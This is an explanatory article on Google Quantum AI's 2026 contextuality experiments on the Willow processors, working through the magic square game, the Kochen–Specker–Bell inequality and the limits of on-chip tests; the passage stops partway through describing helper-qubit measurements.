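# Google's Nonlocal Game and Contextuality Experiments on the Willow Quantum Processor

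## What Google published and the ideas behind it

On 19 November 2026 Google Quantum AI, Google's quantum computing division, published four experiments in the journal *Science*. A quantum computer works with qubits, small physical systems that each give one of two results when measured. The experiments concern contextuality, which means that qubit measurements cannot all have fixed results that stay the same regardless of which compatible measurements are made with them. In each experiment, Google's Willow processors beat a stated limit for players or circuits without quantum resources at a task. The best known task is the magic square game, a cooperative puzzle for two players who cannot communicate with each other. Willow won 98.3% of its rounds, compared with a classical maximum of 88.9%.

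The paper is on pages 870 to 874 of volume 394, number 6826, according to Infobae's *El chip cuántico Willow de Google superó en un juego el límite* (2026), and it made the cover, according to Google's *How we’re putting one of quantum mechanics’ deepest features to the test*. Physicists had known of the work for almost a year from a preprint of 1 December 2025, *Quantum-Classical Separation in Bounded-Resource Tasks Arising from Measurement Contextuality* by Kumar, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), which described all four experiments.

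That preprint has 283 authors. Shashwat Kumar, Eliott Rosenberg, Alejandro Grajales Dau and Rodrigo Cortiñas are listed first, as equal contributors, and Michel Devoret, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is listed last. In the 1980s Devoret helped show that electrical circuits can behave quantum mechanically, which became the foundation for qubits like Willow's, according to TechSpot's *Google claims quantum breakthrough as Willow chip runs algorithm 13,000× faster*. A University of Seville statement carried by Europa Press also names the university's physicist Adán Cabello as a participant. Cabello is not listed as an author on the preprint, but Kumar and colleagues thanked him in the acknowledgments, and one of the four experiments measures an inequality he derived in 2008, so he presumably joined between the preprint and the final version.

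Earlier demonstrations of contextuality had almost all used a few particles. According to ABC Color's *Google prueba experimentalmente la contextualidad, importante para el ordenador cuántico* (2026), Google's researchers wanted to know whether the effect persists and remains useful in the many-qubit systems that make up a quantum computer. They also wanted a way to benchmark hardware, a use that Rui Soares Barbosa discusses in an accompanying comment. Physics sets the best possible score on these tasks, and faster classical supercomputers cannot change it. Google names no immediate commercial application.

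The four experiments differ a good deal in size and in the kind of limit that they test:

| Task | Qubits | Classical limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic square game | 4 | 8/9 of rounds (88.9%) | 98.30% ± 0.01% |
| Kochen–Specker–Bell inequality | 2, plus a helper qubit | score χ of at most 4 (quantum maximum 6) | χ = 5.590 ± 0.008 |
| GHZ parity game | up to 71 | 75% for 3 players, falling towards 50% | above the limit at every size tested, by a shrinking margin |
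| Hidden linear function problem | 9 to 105 | about 50% success at 105 qubits (conjectured) | about 60% success at 105 qubits |

The value of χ is the one Infobae gives for the published paper; the preprint's value was 5.618 ± 0.005. The last classical limit is less well supported than the other three because it rests on a conjecture by Kumar and colleagues about the minimum number of gate layers for a classical circuit. TecnoAndroid's *Google Willow batte le strategie classiche con tutti i 105 qubit* reports that conjecture as a success rate of 50%.

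### What "only a quantum computer can win" leaves out

Two people with only a memorised table of answers can win the magic square game in up to eight rounds out of nine, so the title of Google Research's blog post, *A game you cannot win unless you have a quantum computer*, is wrong if taken literally. The press followed with similar headlines, such as TechSpot's *Google shows its quantum chip can win a logic game*. The two players cannot win every round, or average more than 8/9 over randomly chosen questions. Willow also lost some rounds, about one in sixty.

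The limit of 8/9 comes from the ban on communication, not from a lack of computing power. Giving each player a supercomputer would not raise it, but if the first player could send a single message telling the second which row the referee had assigned, the pair could win every time by classical means. The quantum players exceed the limit while obeying the same ban.

The phrase "bounded-resource tasks" in the paper's title refers to tasks that limit a particular resource. In the two games, that resource is communication. In the hidden linear function problem, it is circuit depth, the number of successive layers of gates. Kumar and colleagues state that nobody has an unconditional proof of quantum advantage for a general model of computation, and they claim separations only under these restrictions. They checked Willow's 105-qubit answers against a simulation on an ordinary computer, which easily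 produced the correct ones.

### Qubits and what one can measure on them

A qubit has two reference states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. An ordinary measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so immediately repeating the measurement gives the same result.

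This ordinary measurement is one of the three standard Pauli measurements, X, Y and Z, each of which gives +1 or −1. It is the Z measurement, with the results labelled +1 for |0⟩ and −1 for |1⟩. X gives +1 with certainty for the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and −1 with certainty for (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Y does the same for (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2, where i is the square root of −1. In the parity game and the hidden linear function problem, Willow's final readout is always a Z measurement. To measure X, the machine first applies a Hadamard gate, which turns the two X states into |0⟩ and |1⟩, and then measures Z.

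The same three letters stand for operations on the state, which makes results easy to predict. X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. Z leaves |0⟩ alone and flips the sign of |1⟩. Y turns |0⟩ into i|1⟩ and |1⟩ into −i|0⟩. If an operation leaves a state unchanged, the corresponding measurement always gives +1. If it flips the sign of the whole state, the measurement always gives −1. Otherwise, the result is at least partly random.

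Two measurements are compatible when neither disturbs the result of the other. If you measure the first, then the second, then the first again, the first result repeats. X and Z on the same qubit are incompatible. Measuring X on a qubit in the state |0⟩ gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and measuring Z after that is also equally likely to give either result. Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of check on Willow. With only compatible measurements in between, two measurements of the same quantity agreed 96.4% of the time, and hardware errors account for the other 3.6%. With incompatible measurements in between, they agreed 50.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

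Measurements on different qubits are always compatible. X₁X₂ is the product of the X results on qubits 1 and 2, and a device can measure it as a single quantity without revealing the individual factors. Measured this way, X₁X₂ is compatible with Z₁Z₂, even though X₁ is incompatible with Z₁. Swapping the order of X and Z on one qubit introduces a minus sign, and the minus signs from the two qubits cancel. In general, two products of Pauli measurements are compatible when their factors are incompatible on an even number of qubits. A context is a set of mutually compatible measurements that are made together.

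### Entanglement and the Bell pair

Qubits are entangled when their joint state cannot be written as a separate state for each qubit. The simplest example is the Bell pair, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If Alice holds one of its qubits and Bob the other, their results always match when both measure Z or both measure X, and are always opposite when both measure Y. But each of them sees +1 and −1 equally often, whatever the other does. Bob cannot tell from his results whether or what Alice measured, so they cannot use the pair to send a message. The players of the magic square game only need to coordinate their answers without communicating, and they do this by sharing two Bell pairs.

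Matching results alone prove little, however, because two sealed envelopes containing copies of the same card would match too. Similarly, the Bell pair could produce all the correlations just listed if each qubit carried fixed values for X, Y and Z from the start, with the two qubits' Y values opposite. Ruling out such fixed values requires a more carefully chosen set of measurements.

### Three qubits that cannot follow instructions

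Kumar and colleagues begin their argument with an example on three qubits in the state (|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√2. This state differs only by its minus sign from the GHZ state, (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, named after the physicists Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger.

Suppose someone measures X on the first qubit and Y on the other two, then multiplies the three results. By the rules above, this combination, written XYY, turns |000⟩ into i·i|111⟩ = −|111⟩, and |111⟩ into (−i)·(−i)|000⟩ = −|000⟩. Applied to |000⟩ − |111⟩, it gives −|111⟩ + |000⟩, which is the same state. The product of the three results is therefore always +1, although each individual result is random. By symmetry, the same holds for YXY and YYX. XXX, however, swaps |000⟩ and |111⟩, which flips the sign of their difference, so the product of the three X results is always −1.

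Now assume that every result existed before the measurement. The three qubits then carry six numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂ and y₃, each of them +1 or −1, and the first three facts say:

x₁y₂y₃ = +1, y₁x₂y₃ = +1, y₁y₂x₃ = +1.

Multiplying the three equations gives x₁x₂x₃ = +1, because each y occurs twice and the square of +1 or −1 is +1. Quantum theory predicts −1 every time, so the six numbers cannot exist as values that stay the same from one combination of measurements to the next. Many refutations of predetermined results depend on comparing frequencies, but here, on ideal hardware, the assumption leads to a wrong prediction in every run.

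### From the example to a game, and from the game to an inequality

A nonlocal game turns such a contradiction into a contest. A referee sends each player a question, and the players answer without communicating. They win or lose together under a rule that everyone knows beforehand, and they can agree on any plan before the questions arrive. Nautilus traces these games to the physicist John Stewart Bell, who was looking for a way to understand entanglement in the 1960s.

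The three-qubit example can be turned into a game for three players. A referee picks XYY, YXY, YYX or XXX at random and tells each player only their own letter. Each player answers +1 or −1. They win if the product of their answers is +1 when two of the letters are Y, or −1 when all three are X. If the players share the three-qubit state, each measures X or Y on their own qubit, according to their letter, and answers with the result. They always win if there are no errors.

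Classical players can do no better than follow a table of six prepared answers. Picking a table at random each round doesn't help, because an average over tables never exceeds the best of them. For any table, the four products multiply to +1, because every entry occurs exactly twice. Winning on all four questions would require three products of +1 and one of −1, which multiply to −1, so every table fails on at least one question. A table of all +1s fails only on XXX, so the classical limit is 75%.

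A Bell inequality is this limit in other units. Physicists usually work with the average value of a product over many runs, written with angle brackets, and combine the averages into one number:

M = ⟨XYY⟩ + ⟨YXY⟩ + ⟨YYX⟩ − ⟨XXX⟩.

M adds the averages for the four questions, with signs chosen so that a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Each term is therefore the winning rate minus the losing rate for that question, and when all four questions are equally likely, the overall winning rate is 1/2 + M/8. Any table of predetermined local answers wins at most three of the four questions, so such answers satisfy M ≤ 3 − 1 = 2, which is a Bell inequality, and win at most 75% of rounds. The quantum players reach M = 4 and win 100% of rounds. A laboratory result has M above 2 exactly when its winning rate is above 75%.

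In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum theory must be incomplete, because physical properties ought to exist whether or not anyone observes them. For decades, no experiment seemed able to settle the question. Bell's inequalities made a test possible, and experiments by Stuart Freedman and John Clauser in 1972 and by Alain Aspect's group in 1982 went against Einstein's view.

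### Contextuality and nonlocality

Each of the six numbers in the example appears in two contexts. For instance, x₁ appears with y₂ and y₃ in one context and with x₂ and x₃ in the other. The argument depends on x₁ having the same value in both, and there are two quite different reasons to believe that it does.

One is the distance between the qubits. If the three qubits are far apart and the players measure at the same moment, no signal can carry information about the other two to the first in time. An experiment that beats the classical limit under these conditions demonstrates nonlocality.

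The other reason is compatibility, and it applies even to qubits that sit side by side. Compatible measurements do not disturb one another's results, so it seems natural to assume noncontextuality, which Jerger, Reshitnyk and colleagues (2016), in *Contextuality without nonlocality in a superconducting quantum system*, define as the demand that results "do not depend on what other measurements are performed in conjunction with them". Contextuality is the failure of this assumption. In an account by EQUS, an Australian research centre for engineered quantum systems, Markus Jerger compares noncontextuality to opening presents, since nobody expects the contents of a parcel to depend on whether a son or a daughter is unwrapping another one at the same time.

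Nonlocality is the special case of contextuality in which the measurements in a context belong to distant parties. Contextuality itself does not require separate parties. The Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem, from the 1960s, shows that fixed, context-independent results cannot reproduce the quantum predictions even for one system with three levels. Jerger and colleagues tested this on a single superconducting circuit, so there were no separate systems for a signal to travel between.

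In the three-qubit example, measuring X on the first qubit gives +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, whichever measurements the other two qubits undergo. Anyone who watched only the first qubit would see no difference between the contexts. The contradiction appears only when one tries to write a single list of values that fits every context. Popular accounts often say that in a contextual system the result of a measurement depends on what else one measures, which is easy to misread as a claim about an observable influence. The statement actually describes how the values in such a list would have to vary with the context if they existed.

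Google's first two experiments use the same three-by-three table of measurements and differ mainly in whether the qubits are divided between players. The magic square game is a nonlocal game whose players need Bell pairs. The inequality tests contextuality without players and needs only two qubits, which can be in any state. Kumar and colleagues point out that, more generally, any proof of strong contextuality that works for every state has a corresponding nonlocal game. On a single chip, though, the qubits that represent Alice and Bob are next to each other, so the experimenters have to rely on the circuit's design rather than distance to rule out communication between them.

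### The Willow processors

Google introduced Willow on 9 December 2024 in *Making quantum error correction work* (Newman and Satzinger, 2024). Willow is a superconducting chip whose qubits are electrical circuits, and it runs at temperatures close to absolute zero. The version announced that day has 105 qubits. *The Google Willow thing* (Aaronson, 2024) lists its first two demonstrations as a qubit protected by error correction and a larger run of random circuit sampling, the task Google already used to compare the speed of its quantum processors with that of classical computers. The contextuality experiments ran directly on the physical qubits without error correction, so hardware errors affected the results.

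Kumar and colleagues used two Willow chips, one with 72 qubits and one with 105. They give error rates for a grid of 71 qubits on the smaller chip and for all 105 on the larger, matching the largest sizes of the parity game and of the hidden linear function problem. The qubits form a two-dimensional grid, and the basic two-qubit gate, CZ, acts on neighbours. It flips the sign of |11⟩ and leaves |00⟩, |01⟩ and |10⟩ unchanged. Qubits that are not adjacent have to become entangled through the ones between them, so a large entangled state takes several rounds of gates to build.

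On the 71-qubit grid, the average error probability is about 0.05% for a single-qubit gate, 0.3% for a two-qubit gate and 0.7% for readout. An excited qubit decays with a characteristic time of 73 microseconds. Gate and readout errors this small have little effect on four qubits, but they accumulate across 71. Even if readout were the only source of error, the chance of reading all 71 qubits correctly would be only about 61%.

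## The magic square game on four qubits

The magic square game needs only four qubits, so hardware errors cost Willow little, and it came within two percentage points of a perfect score. The players are Alice and Bob, and Kumar and colleagues give these rules:

1. Alice and Bob meet and agree on a plan. They may also share any resources they like, including entangled qubits.
2. They separate, and from then on they cannot communicate. The referee picks a row and a column of an empty three-by-three table at random, and tells Alice only the row and Bob only the column.
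3. Alice fills her row with three numbers, each +1 or −1, whose product must be +1. Bob fills his column in the same way, but his product must be −1.
4. They win if they have written the same number in the cell where the row and the column cross.

Alice does not know which of her three cells is in Bob's column, and Bob does not know which of his is in Alice's row. Descriptions of the game use different but equivalent symbols. *Quantum Pseudo-Telepathy*, a 2005 survey by Brassard, Broadbent and Tapp, uses 0s and 1s, with an even sum for each row and an odd sum for each column.

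### Why classical players lose one round in nine

Without quantum resources, Alice and Bob can do no better than prepare their answers in advance. Alice's answers for the three rows fill a three-by-three table, and Bob's answers for the three columns fill another. The players would win every round if the two tables were identical.

But the tables must differ in at least one cell. Each row of Alice's table multiplies to +1, so her nine numbers multiply to (+1)³ = +1. Each column of Bob's table multiplies to −1, so his nine numbers multiply to (−1)³ = −1. The players lose whenever the referee picks a row and column that cross at a cell where the tables differ.

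They can limit the damage to a single cell, as in this example from *The Mermin-Peres Magic Square Game With Three or More Players* (2026):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 for Alice, −1 for Bob |

Alice's third row is −1, −1, +1, which multiplies to +1. Bob's third column is +1, +1, −1, which multiplies to −1. Both players obey their rules, but they disagree only in the bottom right cell. They win on eight of the nine question pairs, which gives the classical limit of 8/9, or 88.9%.

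The players can't raise this limit by sharing a list of random numbers and using it to switch plans from round to round, for the same reason as in the three-player game. Brassard and colleagues prove this for any game whose questions are equally likely.

Shared randomness can spread the losses across all the question pairs. With the table above, the players always win on eight question pairs and always lose on the ninth, so a referee who knew their plan could beat them every time by asking for row 3 and column 3. *Experimental Demonstration of Quantum Pseudotelepathy* (Xu et al., 2022) lists nine optimal tables. If the players use shared randomness to pick one of these each round, they win each question pair with probability 8/9. This protects them from a hostile referee but doesn't change their average.

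### From a proof to a game

The magic square started out as a proof that quantum measurements cannot all have fixed results. The physicists David Mermin and Asher Peres each published a short version in 1990. Mermin's version arranges nine measurements in a three-by-three table, and *Extending and Characterizing Quantum Magic Games* (Arkhipov, 2012) calls it the key to winning the game. Peres later included it in a textbook, but did not present it as a game.

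Adán Cabello published a two-observer version of the argument in 2001, and Padmanabhan Aravind presented the magic square game in 2002. Cabello's setup looks quite different from Aravind's, but Brassard and colleagues found the two games equivalent. Popular accounts muddle the credit for the game a little. Egan, in *The Mermin-Peres Magic Square Game*, attributes the idea of winning with entanglement to Brassard's group, but the group's own survey attributes the game to Aravind, who built on Mermin's work.

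Classical players cannot be sure of winning games of this type, but players who share entanglement can win every round. Brassard and colleagues call these pseudo-telepathy games because the entangled players would seem telepathic to someone who knew only classical physics.

### The quantum strategy

Before they separate, Alice and Bob prepare two Bell pairs. One consists of qubits Q1 and Q3 and the other of Q2 and Q4. Alice takes Q1 and Q2, and Bob takes Q3 and Q4. Each of them also carries a copy of the following table, which contains measurements where the classical table had answers:

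| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | IZ | ZI | ZZ |
| Row 2 | XI | IX | XX |
| Row 3 | −XZ | −ZX | YY |

The first letter in each cell refers to the player's first qubit (Q1 or Q3), and the second letter refers to the other (Q2 or Q4). I means the player does not measure that qubit for that cell. A minus sign means the player flips the sign of the result, so for −XZ, Alice measures the product of X on Q1 and Z on Q2 and writes down its negative.

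The strategy works only if the three measurements in each row or column are compatible, their results multiply to the required number, and Alice's and Bob's results match in the shared cell.

Two products of Pauli measurements are compatible if their factors are incompatible on an even number of qubits. In row 3, for example, XZ and ZX are compatible because X and Z are incompatible and the products have different factors on both qubits. The factors are also incompatible on both qubits for the other two pairs in row 3 and every pair in column 3. In the other rows and columns, the factors are compatible on every qubit.

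The product of three compatible results is fixed if carrying out the three operations one after another multiplies every state by +1 or −1. In row 1, Z occurs twice on each qubit, and applying Z twice changes nothing, so the product is +1. The same is true of X in row 2. Columns 1 and 2 also contain every operation twice, but each has one minus sign, so their products are −1.

Row 3 and column 3 take more work, because the order of the operations matters. Write Z·X for applying X and then Z to the same qubit. This turns |0⟩ into −|1⟩ and |1⟩ into |0⟩, which is i times what Y does. Applying them in the other order, X·Z, turns |0⟩ into |1⟩ and |1⟩ into −|0⟩, which is −i times what Y does. Since applying Y twice changes nothing, it follows that

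Z·X·Y = i and X·Z·Y = −i.

In row 3, the operations on the first qubit multiply to X·Z·Y = −i and those on the second to Z·X·Y = i. The row's two minus signs cancel, so its product is (−i)(i) = +1. In column 3, the operations on each qubit multiply to Z·X·Y = i, so the column's product is i·i = −1. All three rows therefore multiply to +1 and all three columns to −1, as the rules require.

No table of ordinary numbers could do this, because numbers give the same product in any order. Kumar and colleagues attribute Willow's advantage over the classical limit to the fact that matrix products can depend on order, and remark that the scores illustrate why quantum theory has to represent measurable quantities by matrices. The two minus signs in the table are less important. They only adapt the measurements to the rule that every column must multiply to −1. Without them, column 3 would still multiply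 to −1, while the other two columns and all three rows would multiply to +1, which is just as impossible for a table of numbers.

Alice and Bob's results also match in the cell they share. When they make the same measurement on the two halves of a Bell pair, their results agree for X and for Z but are opposite for Y. Y appears in only one cell of the table, YY, and because it appears there twice, the two reversals cancel, so Alice and Bob get the same result in all nine cells.

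*Device-Independent Conference Keys from Parity-Extended Games* (2026) derives the match from a general property of Bell pairs known as the ricochet identity:

(M ⊗ I)|Φ⁺⟩ = (I ⊗ Mᵀ)|Φ⁺⟩.

Here |Φ⁺⟩ is the Bell pair, M is any operation on Alice's half, and Mᵀ is its transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped. Any operation on Alice's half has the same effect on the pair as the transposed operation on Bob's half. The identity extends to two Bell pairs. Each cell P of the table equals its own transpose, because transposing changes only the sign of Y, and the two sign changes in YY cancel. If Alice and Bob both apply P, the effect is therefore the same as if Bob applied P twice, which leaves the shared state unchanged. The product of their two results is then always +1, so the results are equal.

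### One round, step by step

Suppose the referee gives Alice row 2 and Bob column 3. They need to agree in the cell XX.

Alice's row is XI, IX, XX. She measures X on each of her qubits and gets, say, +1 on Q1 and −1 on Q2. Her third entry must be their product, −1, so she writes +1, −1, −1.

Because of the Bell pairs, Bob's qubits are now in the matching states, so measuring X would certainly give +1 on Q3 and −1 on Q4. Bob does not know this. His column is ZZ, XX, YY, and he measures the products ZZ and XX without measuring the qubits individually. XX is certain to give (+1)(−1) = −1. ZZ is equally likely to give +1 or −1. If it gives +1, his third entry must be +1 for the column to multiply to −1, so he writes +1, −1, +1.

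Both have written −1 in the shared cell, so they win. If Bob's ZZ had come out as −1, he would have written −1, −1, −1 and they would still have won. Alice's measurements have four equally likely pairs of results, and each leaves two possibilities for Bob, so this question has eight possible pairs of answers. Brassard and colleagues work through the same question with a different entangled state and also find eight pairs, all of which win.

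A single win proves very little, because a round fills in only five of the nine cells, and five cells can always be filled with numbers that obey both players' rules. Brassard and colleagues criticise a widespread claim that one run of such an experiment can rule out predetermined local answers, since classical players may have been lucky. The evidence has to come from the winning rate over many rounds that include all nine question pairs.

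### Willow's score

Kumar and colleagues used a two-by-two block of qubits on the chip. They assigned the top two qubits to Alice and the bottom two to Bob, and made each Bell pair from a top qubit and the one directly below it.

Some questions require more gates than others. For row 1, Alice can read out both qubits directly. Row 2 and the first two columns require a Hadamard gate on one or both qubits before the readout. Row 3 and column 3 require a two-qubit gate as well. For row 3, Alice can apply a CZ gate to her qubits and then measure X on each, because these measurements give the results that XZ and ZX would have given before the gate. Five of the nine question pairs involve row 3, column 3 or both.

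The team ran each question pair 100,000 times, for a total of 900,000 rounds. Willow won 98.30% ± 0.01% of the rounds and lost about 15,300, while the best classical players would expect to lose 100,000. Its winning rate exceeded the classical limit by 9.4 percentage points, several hundred times the statistical uncertainty, so luck cannot explain the difference.

The 0.01% uncertainty covers only sampling error, and the hardware's performance varies by more than that. In another data set, with 10,000 runs of each question pair, the same strategy won 97.73% ± 0.05%. The 0.57-point difference is small compared with the distance from the classical limit, but it is more than ten times the larger of the two uncertainties. The second decimal in 98.30% is therefore specific to one data set and should not be read as a stable property of the chip.

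### Measuring all three entries

In the standard version, Alice and Bob each measure only two entries and calculate the third. The game allows this, and classical players may do the same. The calculated entry ensures that the players always satisfy their product rules, however noisy the qubits are, so an error can only show up as a mismatch in the shared cell.

Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which each player measured all three entries. Each player stored the results of two measurements in two helper qubits, then made the third measurement on their half of the Bell pairs. The players won a round only if Alice's row multiplied to +1, Bob's column multiplied to −1 and their values for the shared cell matched. In a comparison of the two versions, Willow won 93.55% ± 0.08% of these rounds and 97.73% of the standard ones.

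Strictly speaking, this changes the game, since the original rules don't cover a player who gives a row with the wrong product. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that either the rules or the strategy would have to change, but don't pursue the matter. The classical limit is still 8/9 if such rows count as losses, because a classical plan with a faulty row loses on all three question pairs that include it, so breaking the rule never helps. Willow beat this limit even when its measurements had to satisfy the product rule, though its margin shrank from 8.8 to 4.7 points.

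The extra gates and readouts would be expected to lower the score. To check this, the team simulated both versions on an ordinary computer. They added random errors after the one-qubit and two-qubit gates and flipped some of the final bits, at error rates measured on the same qubits. They simulated each kind of error separately and then all of them together. The losses in the combined simulations were close to the measured losses in both versions, although the simulations left out the decay of excited qubits and assumed that gate errors are completely random.

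A rough calculation suggests that readout was probably the largest source of losses in the standard version. Each player's value for the shared entry depends on one readout if the player measured it directly and two if the player calculated it. Over the nine question pairs, the two players together rely on an average of 8/3 readouts per round. If each readout had a 0.7% error rate, the average on Willow's 71-qubit grid, readout errors alone would cause losses in about 1.9% of rounds. Willow lost only 1.7% from all causes in its best data set, so these four qubits were presumably better than average.

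By the same reasoning, players using this strategy with perfect gates would stay above the classical limit of 8/9 until readout errors reached about 4.5% per qubit. Beating that limit on four qubits is therefore not a demanding test for a chip like Willow, and how close its win rate gets to 100% is more informative.

### Two players on one chip

One objection is that the players are not separate. "Alice" and "Bob" are neighbouring pairs of qubits on one chip, run by a single control system that needs both the row and the column to apply the right gates. An ordinary program with the same information would win every round, beating Willow's score by 1.7 points. It could choose one of the nine optimal classical tables, making sure the faulty cell is not where the row and column meet.

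Much less information would be enough, since a single bit leaked from Alice's side to Bob's could raise the win rate from 88.9% to 100%. With the classical table shown earlier, Alice and Bob disagree only when the referee asks for row 3 and column 3. If Bob has column 3 and learns whether Alice has row 3, he can write −1, +1, +1 when she does and +1, +1, −1 when she doesn't. Both columns multiply to −1, and whichever he uses matches Alice's answer in the cell they share.

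Brassard and colleagues describe what an experiment would need to exclude this. The players must be so far apart, and answer so quickly, that a signal at the speed of light could not carry one player's question to the other in time. Shielding the players from each other is not enough ("No amount of shielding can achieve this requirement"), because nobody can exclude every possible means of communication. The referee must also choose the questions at random, and only after the players have separated, since players who know them in advance can agree on winning answers. The magic square suits such a test well because every combination of row and column is allowed, so two referees in different places can choose independently, whereas in the three-player game only four of the eight combinations of letters are valid questions.

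Google's experiment does not meet these conditions. Light crosses a chip a few centimetres wide in about a tenth of a nanosecond, much faster than the qubits can be read out. The team also ran each of nine fixed question pairs many times, rather than drawing a new pair at random for every round. This does not change the average score of honest players, but it would make cheating very easy. So the experiment cannot rule out predetermined local answers the way experiments with separated players can.

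For the same reason, Infobae's *El juego que ninguna computadora común puede ganar siempre* (2026) goes too far in presenting a score above 88.9% as possible only for a machine that uses quantum physics. Any machine that lets information pass between the players can score that high.

The 98.3% result shows that the two halves of the block shared entanglement, provided that the operations on the top two qubits depended only on the row, those on the bottom two depended only on the column, and nothing else carried information between the halves once the Bell pairs were ready. Under these assumptions, no set of prepared answers can account for 98.3%. The conclusion depends on trusting the circuit, so it can't rule out faked answers.

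There are good reasons to think that hidden communication between the players did not raise the score. The realistic worry is crosstalk, in which a gate on one qubit accidentally disturbs its neighbour. Most such disturbances would lower the score. To raise it, crosstalk would have to carry exactly the right bit and affect Bob's qubits in exactly the right way. Simulations with no communication, based only on the quantum strategy and separately measured error rates, also come close to the losses in both versions of the game, so hidden communication would have to produce the same losses by coincidence.

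Cryptography offers another way to test contextuality on a single chip. The University of Edinburgh's *Techniques* describes a test in which an ordinary computer sends questions to one quantum device over several rounds. The test encrypts the device's state between measurements, which keeps the measurements separate in time rather than in space. It assumes that the device has limited computing power instead of making physical assumptions, such as that the device has no memory. Google's experiment did not use such a protocol, which would need considerably more than four qubits and a few gates.

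### The game as a hardware test

Google's researchers can reply more simply that they were mainly testing their own processor. Alejandro Grajales Dau, one of the preprint's four lead authors, presented the game at a 2026 American Physical Society meeting as part of a method for benchmarking quantum processors. An engineer who wants to know how well a chip prepares and measures Bell pairs gains nothing from faking the score. For this purpose, it is reasonable to assume that the players don't communicate, since the engineer designed the circuit and can check its gates.

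The game is a useful benchmark because perfect qubits would win every round, so every loss is due to the hardware. By contrast, Xu and colleagues point out that even ideal quantum players cannot always win the CHSH game, the standard two-player nonlocal game, where the quantum maximum is about 85% and the classical maximum is 75%. In their conclusion, Kumar and colleagues describe the target as the greatest contextuality that physics allows, whereas earlier experiments aimed only to exceed the classical bound.

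On four qubits, though, the benchmark adds little to what Google already knew. The gate and readout errors its engineers had measured beforehand were enough to account for the score. The researchers say the larger tasks, in which many more qubits have to act together, revealed subtle coherent errors that tests with random gates had missed. Coherent errors are systematic deviations that can build up from gate to gate.

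## Measuring contextuality with an inequality

Google's second experiment applies the nine measurements of the magic square to a single pair of qubits and combines the results into a score, χ, which could not exceed 4 if the results were fixed and independent of context. The experiment has no players, so it doesn't matter whether two halves of the chip can communicate. The main objection is that the measurements happen in sequence, and an imperfect one can change the results of later ones.

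### The Kochen–Specker theorem

Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published their proof against fixed, context-independent results in 1967. Their example was a particle whose spin an experimenter can measure along any direction. The magnitude of the spin along a direction is always 0 or 1, and three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Spooky Quantum Phenomenon You’ve Never Heard Of*. The measurements along three perpendicular directions are compatible, so they form a context. Each direction belongs to many contexts, because an experimenter can keep it fixed and rotate the other two around it.

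If the particle carried a fixed 0 or 1 for every direction, every trio of mutually perpendicular directions would need exactly one 0. Kochen and Specker found 117 directions for which this is impossible. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2021) describes how the proof works. Its building block is a group of eight directions in which a 0 along one direction rules out a 0 along another, although the two are not perpendicular. Because every trio needs a 0, this forces a 0 along a third direction. Repeating the step forces more 0s, until one falls on a direction perpendicular to the first, which would put two 0s in one trio.

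Later proofs are much shorter. In 1996 Cabello and two colleagues found one for four-level systems, such as two qubits. It uses 18 yes–no measurements arranged in nine contexts of four. Quantum theory requires exactly one "yes" in each context, for a total of nine. But each measurement belongs to two contexts, so fixed results would count every "yes" twice and give an even total. The magic square is another short proof of the same theorem. No proof of this kind exists for a single qubit, because one can assign consistent fixed results to all its standard measurements.

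These proofs require their rules to hold exactly, but errors in real measurements sometimes break them. An experiment therefore needs a limit that allows for these errors.

### Deriving the limit of 4

Cabello (2008), in *Experimentally testable state-independent quantum contextuality*, derived such limits from three proofs of the theorem. For the magic square, Google's version is

χ = ⟨R₁⟩ + ⟨R₂⟩ + ⟨R₃⟩ − ⟨C₁⟩ − ⟨C₂⟩ − ⟨C₃⟩ ≤ 4.

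R₁ is the product of the three results in row 1, C₁ is the product for column 1, and so on. Cabello's original inequality has five plus signs and one minus sign because his table lacks the two minus signs in row 3 of Google's. The two versions are equivalent.

To derive the limit, suppose that all nine entries have fixed values of +1 or −1. Each entry appears twice in the six products, once in a row and once in a column, so

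R₁R₂R₃C₁C₂C₃ = +1.

The six terms of χ are R₁, R₂, R₃, −C₁, −C₂ and −C₃. The three minus signs multiply to −1, so the product of all six terms is also −1, and an odd number of them must be −1. If one term is −1, the sum is 5 − 1 = 4. If three are, the sum is 0, and if five are, it is −4. So χ is at most 4 for any table of fixed values, and its average over different tables is also at most 4.

The experimenter cannot measure all nine entries on the same pair of qubits because some are incompatible. Instead, the experimenter measures one context at a time and adds up the six averages, so the test relies on the assumption of noncontextuality.

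In quantum theory, every row product is +1 and every column product is −1 for any state of the qubits, so χ is 6. This is convenient for a hardware test because a badly prepared starting state cannot lower the score. Violating a Bell inequality, by contrast, requires an entangled state.

### 540 measurements in a row

Unlike the players in the standard magic square game, the device has to measure all three entries of a context. Calculating the third entry from the product rule would guarantee a score of 6 regardless of the hardware's quality.

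The experiment also has to measure products without revealing their factors. Column 3 consists of ZZ, XX and YY. Reading Z on each qubit separately would give ZZ, but it would also make the later XX result random. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by adding a third qubit as a helper and reading out only that qubit.

To measure ZZ with a helper qubit, the device prepares the helper in |0⟩ and applies a Hadamard gate, which turns it into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. It then applies a CZ gate between the helper and each of the two qubits in turn. Each CZ gate flips the sign of the helper's |1⟩ part if the other qubit is in |1⟩. Two flips cancel, so the sign changes only if the two qubits differ. A second Hadamard gate converts the sign into a readable result, which is |0⟩ if the qubits are the same and |1⟩ if they differ. For products that contain X or Y, single-qubit gates rotate the qubits beforehand and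 back afterwards. After reading the helper, the device resets it to |0⟩ for the next measurement.

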